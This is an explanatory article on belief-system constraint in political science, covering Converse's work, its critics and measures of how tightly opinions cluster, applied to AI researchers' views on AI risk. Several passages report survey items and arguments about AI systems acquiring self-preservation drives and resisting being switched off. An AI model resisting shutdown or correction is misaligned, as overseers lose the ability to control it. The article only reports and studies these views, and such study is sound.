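# Belief-system constraint and clustered expert opinion on AI risk

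## What does it mean for one belief to constrain another?

In political science, constraint is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. Philip Converse gave the term its present meaning in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), a study of American voters and politicians. He argued that political elites, meaning people who engage with politics professionally or intensely, hold tightly constrained opinions, while most of the public does not. Sociologists and political scientists have since used the idea to study polarization. It also bears on the newer dispute among artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, who disagree widely about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe. Those who differ on one point about its risks often seem to differ on several others.

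Suppose Ines and Viktor are AI researchers. Ines thinks people will always be able to switch off an AI system that misbehaves, and Viktor doubts it. Anyone who has followed the debate will guess that Ines also expects future systems to be tools without goals of their own and finds the warnings of catastrophe overstated, and that Viktor disagrees with her on both points. These three questions are lightly reworded from a survey of 111 AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that experts who agreed with one of Ines's answers tended to agree with the other two.

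The first answer does not settle the others. A system with no goals could be very hard to switch off if a power grid had come to depend on it, and a system with goals could have a good off switch. Ines could also trust the switch yet still fear a catastrophe, because the people in charge might choose not to use it. So the guess rests on something other than strict deduction, and Converse's vocabulary describes what that is.

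### Converse's terms

Converse defined a belief system as a configuration of ideas and attitudes held together by some form of constraint or "functional interdependence". He distinguished static from dynamic constraint. Static constraint is how successfully an observer could predict a person's other opinions from one known opinion. In his example, an observer in the early 1960s could bet that someone who opposed expanding Social Security, the American public pension scheme, was a conservative who also opposed nationalizing private industries, federal aid to education and a sharply progressive income tax. Static constraint comes in degrees, and Converse measured it as an average among individuals. The guess about Ines therefore relies on a pattern across AI researchers, and it can be wrong about her even if the pattern is real.

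Dynamic constraint is the probability that when one idea changes status for a person, for instance from true to false, the person will feel a need to adjust something else to compensate. Suppose an experiment convinces Ines that capable systems resist shutdown. If she now also doubts that future AIs will be mere tools, her beliefs show dynamic constraint. If she accepts the finding but changes no other belief, they do not, even if her earlier beliefs fitted together well. Coppock and Green (2020) point out in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* that an enormous literature deals with static constraint, while researchers rarely study dynamic constraint, especially by experiment. Part of the reason is surely practical. One survey can show which opinions occur together, but to test whether changing one belief changes another, researchers have to change the first.

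Two more of Converse's terms describe the parts and the extent of a belief system. Centrality is the firmness of a belief when something has to give. Converse imagined a voter who favors a policy, likes a party and knows with satisfaction that the party favors the policy too. The party then reverses its position. Once the voter can no longer deny the reversal, he can think less of the party or change his mind about the policy, and whichever attitude survives is the more central one. A young researcher who admires a senior scientist, and shares his calm about AI, would face much the same choice on the day he announced that he was alarmed. (Network studies use "centrality" for something else, a score for a belief's position in a graph.)

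Range is the variety of things a belief system covers. Converse's examples of narrow systems were beliefs about the proper ritual of baptism and about the effects of weather on health. His example of a wide system linked control of the means of production with the social role of religion and a doctrine of aesthetics. Opinions about AI could be narrow or wide. One person's may cover only the behavior of future machines, while another's may also cover economic growth, the history of technology and the conduct of governments.

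Converse named three sources of constraint. Some combinations of beliefs are logically inconsistent, as when someone wants higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance together. Ideas with no logical connection can still be linked psychologically, often through a "crowning posture", a broad premise about people or society from which many particular opinions seem to follow. The links can also be social, because people in similar positions share interests and information, and because most people receive opinions in ready-made packages. He thought the logical sources mattered least and the social ones most.

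Because beliefs come in packages, people can know "what goes with what" without knowing why. Converse expected that a very large majority of Americans had picked up the notion that Communists are atheists, but he would have been surprised if more than a quarter of them even tried to explain the connection. Knowledge of what goes with what spreads more easily because it is simpler, and constraint is weak where it has not spread. One man in his interviews called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood for the working man against the rich, yet he felt strongly that private business should handle electric power and housing. Converse thought the man would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists were supposed to want.

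Some AI experts may likewise know that two ideas belong together without knowing the argument that connects them. The usual argument connecting goals to off switches, called instrumental convergence, is that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it cannot reach the goal once somebody has turned it off. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, yet 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Some of the experts unfamiliar with the term no doubt knew the argument anyway.

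A pairing of beliefs can also look more logical than it is. Converse's example was Britain's entry into the European Common Market. When the issue was new, observers often predicted that the Conservatives would oppose entry and Labour would support it. By the time Converse wrote, the Conservatives officially favored entry and Labour's leaders had come out against it. He thought such alignments came to seem natural once the parties had taken sides. This is a reason for some caution about Ines and Viktor, because an informed reader's ability to fill in their answers easily is evidence that the opinions occur together, but much weaker evidence that one implies another.

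### Correlation, and what averages hide

The standard measure of static constraint is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the answers to two questions rise and fall together. In an invented example, three groups of four researchers rate two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first statement is that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and the second is that catastrophic risks are overstated. In each group, the four researchers answer 1, 2, 4 and 5 to the first statement.

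| Switching off (all groups) | Risks overstated, group A | Risks overstated, group B | Risks overstated, group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Average: 3 | Average: 3 | Average: 3 | Average: 3 |
| | Correlation: 1 | Correlation: 0.8 | Correlation: 0 |

The coefficient comes from subtracting the average from every answer, multiplying each researcher's two results, adding up the products and dividing by 10, the largest sum these answers allow. The sum is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10 in group A, 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 in group B and 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0 in group C, so the coefficients are 1, 0.8 and 0. In group A the first answer determines the second exactly. In group B it shows which side the second answer is on but not the precise score. In group C a straight-line prediction from the first answer does no better than guessing the average every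 time. If group A's second answers ran in the opposite order, the coefficient would be −1 and prediction would be just as easy, so Converse compared levels of constraint by the size of the coefficient, ignoring its sign. Opinions in real surveys are much noisier than those in groups A and B.

All three groups contain the same answers to each statement, arranged differently among their members, so their averages are identical. Average agreement therefore can't be used to measure constraint. Field's experts averaged 2.76 on the statement about turning AIs off, 3.06 on AIs as tools and 3.13 on overstated risks, all close to the midpoint of 3. Those averages alone would fit group A or group C equally well.

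In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) illustrate how constraint affects a whole population with an imaginary one in which half the people prefer green and half yellow, and half prefer circles and half triangles. If the two preferences are unrelated, a quarter of the population falls into each of the four combinations. If they correlate perfectly, half the people want green circles and half want yellow triangles, so nobody shares one preference with each group. A poll about color alone, or shape alone, would give the same results in both cases.

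Baldassarri and Gelman's second example has four opinions, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). If the correlation between any two of the opinions is r, the variance of people's average positions on all four is (1 + 3r)/4. When r is 0, this variance is 0.25, because people's leanings on different issues mostly cancel out. It rises to 0.625 when r is 0.5 and to 1 when r is 1. When they divided this population into two clusters, a higher correlation brought people closer to others in their own cluster and further from those in the other one. The average distance between all pairs of people stayed about the same.

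### The opinions in a view on AI risk

A view on AI risk contains at least six opinions that a person could in principle hold separately: when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, whether AI systems will acquire goals, whether people can control those systems, how society will respond, how likely a catastrophe is, and what policy should follow.

When a researcher expects AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Field told respondents that AGI meant AI systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", possibly with other advanced capabilities; other surveys use other thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a wave of that panel that asked for AGI dates. Giving an early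 date does not commit a researcher to alarm, because someone can expect AGI within a few years and also think it will be docile.

Ines and Viktor disagree about goals and control, and so do real experts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast. One comparison was between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether a catastrophic failure would be recoverable, and whether the historical pattern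 of countermeasures catching up with new technologies applies to such failures. The analysis also found four further disagreements, all of which would disappear if the two men agreed about gradual growth. This finding describes how their arguments depend on one another, but a transcript can't be used to test for dynamic constraint in a person, such as whether LeCun himself would revise those other opinions if he changed his mind about gradual growth.

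The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, run from May 19 to June 10, with separate questions on society's response to AI and the likelihood of catastrophe. The median expert saw a 50% chance that, before the end of the decade, safety concerns would lead the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union to limit a new AI system's first release to the public. The median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. (P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, usually refers to a more drastic outcome, such as human extinction.) Some forecasters connected the two subjects in their written reasons, saying they expected smaller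 disasters to bring protective rules before deaths reached the threshold. But the medians for the separate questions don't show whether the experts who expect a restriction are the same people who gave catastrophe a low probability.

Views on policy also depend on value judgments. Field asked when humanity should build AGI. The answers ranged from never, through "eventually, but not soon" and a moderate "soon", to as fast as possible. Two researchers who both put P(doom) at 5% could choose different answers because one gives more weight to the expected benefits.

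Some participants describe their own opinions as a package. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a position that combines a description of present AI, a prediction and a prescription. They expect economic effects to take decades, regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and warn that drastic interventions against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal. They write that the assumptions, vocabulary, readings of evidence and predictions behind such a position "form a tight bundle within each worldview", and the view of AI as impending superintelligence is another such bundle. This is useful testimony from two people who know why they hold their own beliefs, but it doesn't show how many other researchers combine their opinions in the same way.

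### Extreme, two-peaked and bundled opinions

People who call AI experts polarized may mean quite different patterns of opinion. *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, 1996) separates these patterns and gives each its own measure.

An opinion is extreme if it lies near the end of a scale. People can hold extreme opinions without disagreeing, as when everyone in a room chooses the highest answer. DiMaggio and colleagues tracked how spread out opinions were, using the variance, which is largest when people are split between the two ends.

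Opinions are two-peaked when answers gather around two separate points with few people between them. Kurtosis measures this pattern. It is 0 for a bell curve and approaches −2 as a distribution splits in two. A two-peaked group can still be quite moderate, because the two points may be close together. If half a group answers 2 and the other half 4, kurtosis is −2 and the variance is 1. If the halves answer 1 and 5, kurtosis is still −2 but the variance is 4.

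Bundling is the pattern of opinions that occur together across people, whatever the cause. Because it is a relation among several questions, the distribution of answers to any one question can't reveal it. DiMaggio and colleagues measured it with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises as the answers to a set of questions correlate more strongly. To show why bundling matters, they imagined a population in which everybody takes an extreme position on every issue and picks a side on each by flipping a coin. Opinion on every issue then has the greatest possible spread and two sharp peaks, but opinions on different issues are uncorrelated, as in group C. They thought politics in such a world might be "tiresomely disputatious", but that people could organize only around narrow single-issue campaigns. In Baldassarri and Gelman's bell-shaped population, by contrast, opinions are completely bundled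 at a correlation of 1, although most people are moderate on every issue.

Field reports that Yampolskiy puts P(doom) at 99% and LeCun puts it at effectively zero, which shows how far apart two people are on one question. A chart of P(doom) for a thousand researchers could show whether their estimates have one peak or two, but not whether the researchers form camps, meaning groups that share a bundle of opinions. Identifying camps would require the same researchers to answer the questions about goals, control, timing and policy as well.

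## What did Converse find about politicians and voters, and has it held up?

Converse measured static constraint by comparing the same people's answers to several questions. His data came from 1958, when the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan questioned candidates for the US Congress and a national sample of the electorate about seven issues. Four were domestic: whether the federal government should secure jobs for people who want them, help pay for schools, be involved in housing, and act against racial discrimination. The other three were economic aid to poorer countries, military support abroad, and whether the United States should keep out of the world's problems. The seven issues and party preference gave 28 pairs of opinions to compare in each group.

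Converse used a coefficient called gamma, which compares every possible pair of respondents. A pair is concordant if the person who is keener on federal school aid is also keener on federal housing, and discordant if the order is reversed. Tied pairs don't count. Gamma is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by their sum, so it runs from −1 to 1 like an ordinary correlation.

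Gamma often comes out higher than the ordinary correlation, however. In a group of 100 people, 50 might want both federal school aid and federal housing, 25 school aid only, and 25 neither. Nobody wants housing only, so there are no discordant pairs and gamma is 1, while the ordinary correlation is about 0.58. Converse chose gamma because he wanted to count this stepwise pattern as constraint. His figures therefore aren't directly comparable with the ordinary correlations in most later surveys.

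| Average gamma, ignoring sign | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The candidates' lowest average coefficient, for domestic issues paired with foreign ones, is slightly higher than the public's highest. Converse warned that such averages have little statistical meaning and offered them only as a crude summary of the full table.

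Some pairs of opinions also had opposite correlations in the two groups. Candidates who favored federal aid to schools tended to favor an active role in the world (0.35), while voters who favored school aid tended slightly to oppose one (−0.17). Anyone who assumed that voters combined these opinions as politicians did would have guessed voters' views less accurately than someone who assumed no connection.

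The two groups answered different questions. Voters agreed or disagreed with short statements, while most of the candidates' questions set out alternative policies. On housing, for example, voters judged whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private businessmen, and candidates said whether they approved of federal funds for public housing. Converse explained that sophisticated people are uncomfortable answering questions simple enough for the general public.

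This difference may have distorted the public's figures. Agreeing with the statements on jobs, schools and discrimination meant supporting federal action, but agreeing with the housing statement meant opposing it. Among voters, the three pairs among jobs, schools and discrimination have coefficients of 0.45, 0.34 and 0.29. The three pairs that include housing have coefficients of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.08, although housing was one of the most tightly connected issues among the candidates. Some people agree with nearly any statement an interviewer reads out, which would push the first three coefficients up and the other three down. Unfamiliarity could also explain the weak results for housing, since voters changed their answers to this question more than to any other when interviewed again two years later. Either way, the public's average of 0.23 is rough.

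Converse expected voters' answers to correlate at least as strongly as politicians' when several questions concern the same visible group, because a voter's feelings about that group can determine all the answers. Voters' opinions on fair treatment for Black Americans and on school desegregation had a gamma of 0.57, higher than any of the 28 coefficients in the public's table. The closest equivalent for the candidates was 0.31. Their question on segregated schools also mentioned federal aid to education, and some candidates answered with that in mind. Converse excluded those candidates, but the comparison is still looser than the others.

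### How voters explained their choices

How well people explain their politics in ideological terms might not reflect how well organized their opinions are, so Converse looked at voters' explanations separately. In 1956 interviewers had asked a national sample to evaluate the parties and candidates in their own words. He sorted the replies into five "levels of conceptualization" according to how broad a grasp of politics each seemed to show.

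| Level | What the person relied on | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologue | An abstract yardstick, nearly always liberal versus conservative | 2.5% |
| Near-ideologue | Such a yardstick, but in passing or with doubtful understanding | 9% |
| Group interest | Which groups a party would help or hurt | 42% |
| Nature of the times | War, peace, prosperity or depression, or one narrow policy | 24% |
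| No issue content | Party loyalty, a candidate's personality, or nothing | 22.5% |

Political information, education and involvement all fell steadily from the top level to the bottom. Four years later, interviewers returned to the same people and asked whether one party was more conservative than the other, and what that meant. About 37% could not give a meaning. Another 17% gave what Converse counted as a broad philosophy, such as different attitudes to change or to the power of the federal government. Nearly half of those who offered a meaning talked about spending and saving. One person thought the Republicans were more conservative because they were "more saving with money and our natural resources". Converse graded generously, and remarked that a teacher would probably have passed no more than 10% of the sample.

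These results fit the 1958 correlations. Few voters used the idea that would have connected the seven issues, and their opinions on those issues were only weakly correlated.

### Why voters' answers changed

Correlations across the population would also be low if every voter had a coherent outlook unlike anyone else's. Converse reasoned that such opinions should at least be stable. In interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960, only about 13 in 20 took the same side on a typical issue in two successive interviews. Coin flips would have produced 10 in 20. He had no repeated interviews with politicians, but he judged from the match between their answers and their votes in Congress that about 18 in 20 would have stayed on the same side.

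Voters' answers in 1956 predicted their 1960 answers as accurately as their 1958 answers did. If voters had gradually changed their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion on an issue and everyone else answers at random.

The model makes a prediction that a third interview can test. Suppose 20 people out of 100 have a fixed opinion and 80 flip a coin each time. At the second interview, about 40 of the coin-flippers will switch sides. The other 60 will seem consistent, but 40 of them will have repeated their answer by luck. Everyone who switched must be a coin-flipper, so their second and third answers should be uncorrelated. Among those who stayed, the correlation should be about 0.33, because a third of them have fixed opinions.

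Converse ran this test on the question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. The model predicted a correlation of 0.00 between the 1958 and 1960 answers of voters who had switched sides between 1956 and 1958, and the actual figure was 0.004. For those who had not switched, it predicted 0.47, and the actual figure was 0.49. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on the question. The model fitted the other issues less closely, which he attributed to a small number of people who had genuinely changed their minds.

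Converse used the term "issue public" for the people who hold a real opinion on an issue, and he found that different issues had different publics. When he correlated two issues using only people who seemed to belong to both publics, the coefficients came much closer to the candidates'. Much of the gap between politicians and voters in 1958 may therefore have come from voters who had no opinion on one issue or the other. But he identified the issue publics partly by removing people whose answers were unstable, which would also have removed many people who were confused by a badly written question.

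### Were the questions to blame?

A vague question can make a person with a firm opinion look inconsistent. She may read "help" as loans in one interview and as grants in the next. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated the extent of this vagueness, applied the estimates to Converse's evidence, and concluded that nearly all the inconsistency came from the questions rather than the respondents.

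Vague questions also weaken the correlations between issues. Statisticians call this attenuation, and the standard formula for it is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between answers to questions x and y. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences of opinion. It ranges from 0, when the variation is all noise, to 1, when none of it is.

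Suppose voters' real opinions on two domestic issues correlate at 0.53, the average for candidates in 1958, and each survey question has a reliability of 0.43. The correlation measured in the survey will be 0.53 × √(0.43 × 0.43) = 0.53 × 0.43, or about 0.23, which matches the public's average in Converse's table.

The figure of 0.43 is realistic. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, examined Americans who answered the same four questions on economic policy in 1972 and 1976 for the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The correlation between people's two answers to the same question averaged 0.43. The exact match with Converse's table is partly luck, because his coefficients are gammas and the candidates' answers also contained some noise. The calculation also assumes that nobody's real opinion changed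 in four years. Still, an ordinary amount of noise could in principle produce the whole difference between politicians and voters on domestic issues.

One remedy is to ask several questions on the same subject and average the answers, so that random errors partly cancel out. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) did this with scales of up to 25 economic questions. They found that people's positions on the long scales were much more stable than their answers to single questions, and argued that most citizens have stable views on broad subjects.

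But averaging reduces random noise whatever its source, including noise from people who have no opinion and pick an answer on the spot. A better test is to compare well-informed and badly informed people, since both should give unstable answers if the questions are at fault. Several researchers had tried this using quizzes of general political knowledge, with mixed results. In the 1972–76 interviews, the correlation over time on the four-question economic scale was 0.57 for the least knowledgeable fifth of respondents and 0.67 for the most knowledgeable fifth. This small difference favored the view that the questions were at fault.

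Freeder and colleagues measured whether people knew "what goes with what" rather than their general political knowledge, because a person might know the length of a senator's term without knowing which party favors guaranteed jobs. They counted someone as knowing this on an issue only if he placed the Democratic presidential candidate to the left of the Republican in both the 1972 and 1976 surveys. The correlation between people's own positions in those two years was 0.88 for the 8% of respondents who did this on all four economic issues, and 0.36 for the 35% who did it on none.

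Other American surveys and British surveys gave similar results. Across six panels with four-question scales, the average correlation was 0.82 for people who placed the parties or candidates correctly every time and 0.34 for those who never did. Adding questions to a scale barely improved stability among people who lacked this knowledge, although it should have helped a good deal if bad questions were the main reason their answers were unstable. The same person also gave more stable answers on issues where she knew the parties' positions than on issues where she did not, so a careful or attentive character cannot explain the result.

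On most issues, people who knew where their party stood but disagreed with it also gave unstable answers, though there were exceptions such as abortion and marijuana. Freeder and colleagues estimated that only 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on a typical policy issue. They did not determine whether people's party shapes their views or their views shape their choice of party. Some people probably learn their party's position and adopt it, while others care about an issue first and choose the party that agrees with them.

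This is the strongest evidence that Converse was at least partly right, but it also changes his explanation somewhat. He emphasized a broad understanding of politics, but the later results suggest that someone can have stable opinions after learning which side holds which position, even with little idea why. Measurement error still matters, so a correlation from one survey will usually understate how closely people's opinions fit together.

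Researchers still disagree about why people's answers change. Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind, so their answers can change even if they aren't misreading the question or answering at random. Michigan State University describes research in the United States and the Netherlands in which people who identified with an ideology had more stable positions on issues, while education and political interest made no significant difference. Those results fit poorly with a theory that explains stable opinions by how much information people have.

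More recently, in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?*, Jenke and King ran nine direct tests of the measurement-error explanation, focusing on the 2008 ANES questionnaire. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, improving the questions did not solve the instability, and the idea that people have no real preferences did not fully explain it either.

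### Belief publics

Low correlations can also come from mixing groups that organize their opinions differently. In the invented example in the previous section, group A's answers about switching off AI and about overstated risks had a correlation of 1. Suppose four more researchers give the same answers to the first question but the opposite answers to the second. The products add up to 10 in group A and −10 in the new group, so the correlation for all eight people is 0. But within each group, a researcher's first answer still predicts her second perfectly.

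Veerman (1981), in *Belief Publics or Elites?*, called such groups belief publics and searched for them in a 1971 survey of 1,302 Danes. The overall results seemed to support Converse, since the average correlation among 32 political statements was only 0.103 and few people explained their vote in ideological terms. Veerman then grouped the statements into six scales and picked out the 128 people who scored near either end of both the trust in politicians scale and the economic liberalism scale. Of these, 85 scored high on one scale and low on the other, while 43 scored high on both or low on both. He compared these two subgroups on the remaining scales and found three correlations that were negligible among all 128 people but substantial within the subgroups, where they ran in opposite directions.

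He could make 15 such selections from different pairs of scales, and together they covered 47% of the sample. He also looked for a small, sophisticated elite with more coherent opinions than everyone else, and found no sign of one. He thought a large part of the Danish public had organized opinions that did not show up in the national figures.

The example shows that correlations can cancel out, but it is weaker evidence that they usually do. Choosing people from the ends of a scale strengthens correlations by itself, because it leaves out everyone in the middle. With only 43 people in one subgroup, some sizable correlations will also appear by chance. Veerman himself cites a Dutch study from the same period in which the average correlation between opinions on seven issues was 0.493 for members of parliament and 0.121 for the public. Belief publics could explain that gap only if the politicians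 all organized their opinions in much the same way while the public had several ways of doing so. This is possible, and it would mean that politicians differ from the public in sharing one structure, while ordinary people's opinions could still be organized.

The objection applies to any survey that reports a single correlation for a mixed population. If the prospect of early AGI alarmed researchers at safety institutes and pleased researchers at technology companies, a survey of both might find no correlation between how soon respondents expected AGI and how alarmed they were.

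### Have voters become more constrained?

Americans' political opinions fit together better now than they did in the 1950s, though how much better, and for whom, depends on the measure. In ANES surveys from 1972 to 2004, Baldassarri and Gelman found that people's opinions on issues had become considerably more closely tied to their party, but only slightly more closely tied to their opinions on other issues.

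Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, reported much stronger connections among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey. Among those who did not support higher taxes on the rich, 73% wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16% of those who did. Of those who wanted to stay in Iraq, 89% did not favor government action on global warming, compared with 37% of those who wanted to pull out. These percentages correspond to gammas of about 0.87 and 0.86, higher than any coefficient for the congressional candidates of 1958. The comparison favors the 2008 voters because Zaller reduced each question to two answers, counting "no opinion" as conservative, and reducing answers in this way tends to raise gamma. Even so, these voters' opinions on different issues were strongly connected.

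Zaller saw nothing sophisticated in linking views on abortion with views on taxes, or views on national health insurance with views on handgun control. He suspected that well-informed people had mostly picked up the whole set from political leaders they trusted. He acknowledged that a single survey cannot show this, because people with similar values might reach similar conclusions on their own.

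Researchers also disagree about how far the change has spread. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* used repeated interviews from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and corrected for measurement error. It found that opinions became more ideological among both sophisticated and unsophisticated citizens, and that they were more stable in all three periods than Converse would have expected. Coppock and Green (2022) cite a conflicting study by Jewitt and Goren, who found this increase only among the people most interested and active in politics.

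Coppock and Green conclude that constraint is probably stronger than in Converse's day, but that ordinary voters' opinions on different subjects still correlate weakly, and more weakly than those of elites. They also cite Freeder and colleagues for the claim that 20–40% of Americans have constrained opinions, but that estimate is of how many people have stable opinions. Stability and constraint usually go together, because answers that keep changing cannot predict one another well, but someone could hold an unusual combination of opinions for decades. Converse's finding that elites' opinions are more constrained than the public's has therefore held up despite much criticism, though his picture of an electorate with almost no organized opinions now looks too bleak.

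### From politicians to other specialists

Converse expected newspaper editors and political writers to resemble the congressional candidates. He also thought that questions on religious controversies would show the same contrast between clergy and their church members that he found between candidates and voters, but he had no survey of clergy to support this.

The same reasoning applies to any field with a long-running argument. Specialists hear the same positions defended together year after year and learn which opinions belong to which side. Outsiders pick up a few of the opinions but miss the connections. Specialists' answers should therefore correlate more strongly, even across subjects that outsiders would treat as separate, and change less from one interview to the next. On questions about one visible group, outsiders' answers might be as consistent as specialists' or more so. For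 example, questions about whether to trust large technology companies could produce very consistent answers from people who have never thought about how an AI system might acquire goals.

Converse's findings are harder to apply to AI researchers than to politicians. Members of Congress have to take positions on schools and foreign aid as part of the job, but a researcher can spend a career making image classifiers more accurate without taking any position on existential risk. Converse recognized that people follow some subjects closely and ignore others, and an AI researcher could well be an expert on training neural networks but know as little about whether the technology threatens humanity as an ordinary voter knows about politics. Most of the experts in Field's survey did not know the term "instrumental convergence" well, which suggests that many had not followed the argument about risk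 closely.

AI researchers have no official parties whose positions they can learn, although well-known scientists and companies may serve the same purpose. If Converse's account carries over, people who follow the debate about AI risk should have the most tightly constrained opinions on it, whatever their technical standing. Colleagues who don't follow the debate should be more like Converse's voters, whose opinions on different issues were only loosely connected.

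## How is the tightness of a belief network measured?

Three opinions about AI have only three pairwise correlations, which a reader can take in at a glance, but twenty opinions have 190. To compare the constraint in two groups' opinions, a researcher has to reduce these correlations to one or two numbers, and the result depends on several choices about how to do so.

Researchers often measure tightness with a belief network, a graph in which each node is an opinion and each link is a statistical association between two opinions. The graph helps distinguish how tightly the opinions are connected overall from which opinion is most central, two properties that are easy to confuse.

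### From answers to a network

The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each respondent and a column for each survey item, then correlates every pair of columns. With k items there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 items have 10 correlations and 40 items have 780. Each item becomes a node, and each correlation the weight of a link. Two items with opposite wording, such as "AI will stay under control" and "AI will escape control", should correlate negatively, so most measures of tightness ignore the sign, as Converse did.

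The ordinary correlation treats the step from "neutral" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Some researchers prefer the polychoric correlation, which assumes that the answers to each question reflect underlying opinions with a bell-shaped distribution, and estimates how closely those opinions correlate. It is usually higher than the ordinary correlation, so a polychoric network will usually look tighter than an ordinary one built from the same answers.

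A bigger choice is between correlations and partial correlations. A partial correlation is the association that remains between two items after the researcher holds the others constant. With three items x, y and z, where a is the correlation between x and y, b between x and z, and c between y and z, the formula is:

partial correlation of x and y = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Suppose x is the belief that AI systems will acquire goals, z is doubt about the off switch, and y is support for slowing development. If x and z correlate at 0.7, z and y at 0.7, and x and y at 0.49, the partial correlation of x and y, controlling for z, is 0. A network built from partial correlations would therefore connect x and y only through z. Bertero (2025) prefers partial correlations in *Beyond constraint*, a study of Italian voters, because ordinary ones risk spurious links.

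But partial correlations can also create links. Suppose fear of losing control of AI and fear of governments misusing it are unrelated, but each correlates at 0.5 with a person's overall worry. Holding overall worry constant gives the two fears a partial correlation of −0.33, because someone who is very worried but not about control is probably worried about governments. Partial correlations also shrink as a survey gets longer. If every pair of items correlates at 0.5, each partial correlation is 0.2 in a survey of 5 items and 0.05 in a survey of 20. Ordinary correlations are therefore the better measure of static constraint, which is about how well one belief predicts another, while partial correlations are more useful for working out which links might be direct.

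The last step is to decide what to do with weak links. Some researchers delete every link below a cutoff, so a correlation of 0.16 might stay while one of 0.14 is deleted, although few surveys are accurate enough to distinguish the two. Others keep only statistically significant links, which makes the network depend on the size of the survey. A correlation of about 0.05 is significant with 1,500 respondents, but with 111 it must be about 0.19. Keeping every link with its weight is usually safer. Squaring the correlations then reduces the relative influence of weak links, since 0.5 becomes 0.25 while 0.1 becomes 0.01.

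### One number for the whole network

The simplest measure of tightness is the average absolute correlation:

average |r| = (sum of |r| over all pairs) / (k(k − 1)/2)

Converse's 0.53 for candidates and 0.23 for the public on domestic issues are averages of this kind, with gamma in place of r.

Another measure is the share of variance on the first dimension. After the researcher rescales every item to a variance of 1, k items have a total variance of k. She then combines them into a single score for each person, choosing weights (whose squares must add up to 1) that give the score the largest possible variance. Mathematicians call this variance the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table and write it λ₁. The measure is:

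share on the first dimension = λ₁ / k

If the share is close to 100%, one score captures nearly all the differences between people. American political scientists often find that such a score runs roughly from liberal to conservative.

When every pair of items has the same positive correlation r, the weights that maximize the variance of the score are all 1/√k. The k items then contribute 1/k each to the variance, for a total of 1. The k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different items contribute r/k each, for a total of (k − 1)r. The largest eigenvalue is therefore λ₁ = 1 + (k − 1)r.

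| Number of items | Correlation between every pair | λ₁ | Share on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 14.5% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 52.5% |

Baldassarri and Gelman's formula for four opinions, (1 + 3r)/4, is the same quantity with k equal to 4. The table also shows that the percentage means little without the number of items. With five items, a share of 28% is only 8 points above what uncorrelated items would give. At the same weak correlation, the share falls to 14.5% when a survey grows from 5 items to 20. The share is therefore easier to interpret when compared with 1/k, its value when no items are correlated. A researcher can also calculate (λ₁ − 1)/(k − 1), which equals r when all the correlations are equal.

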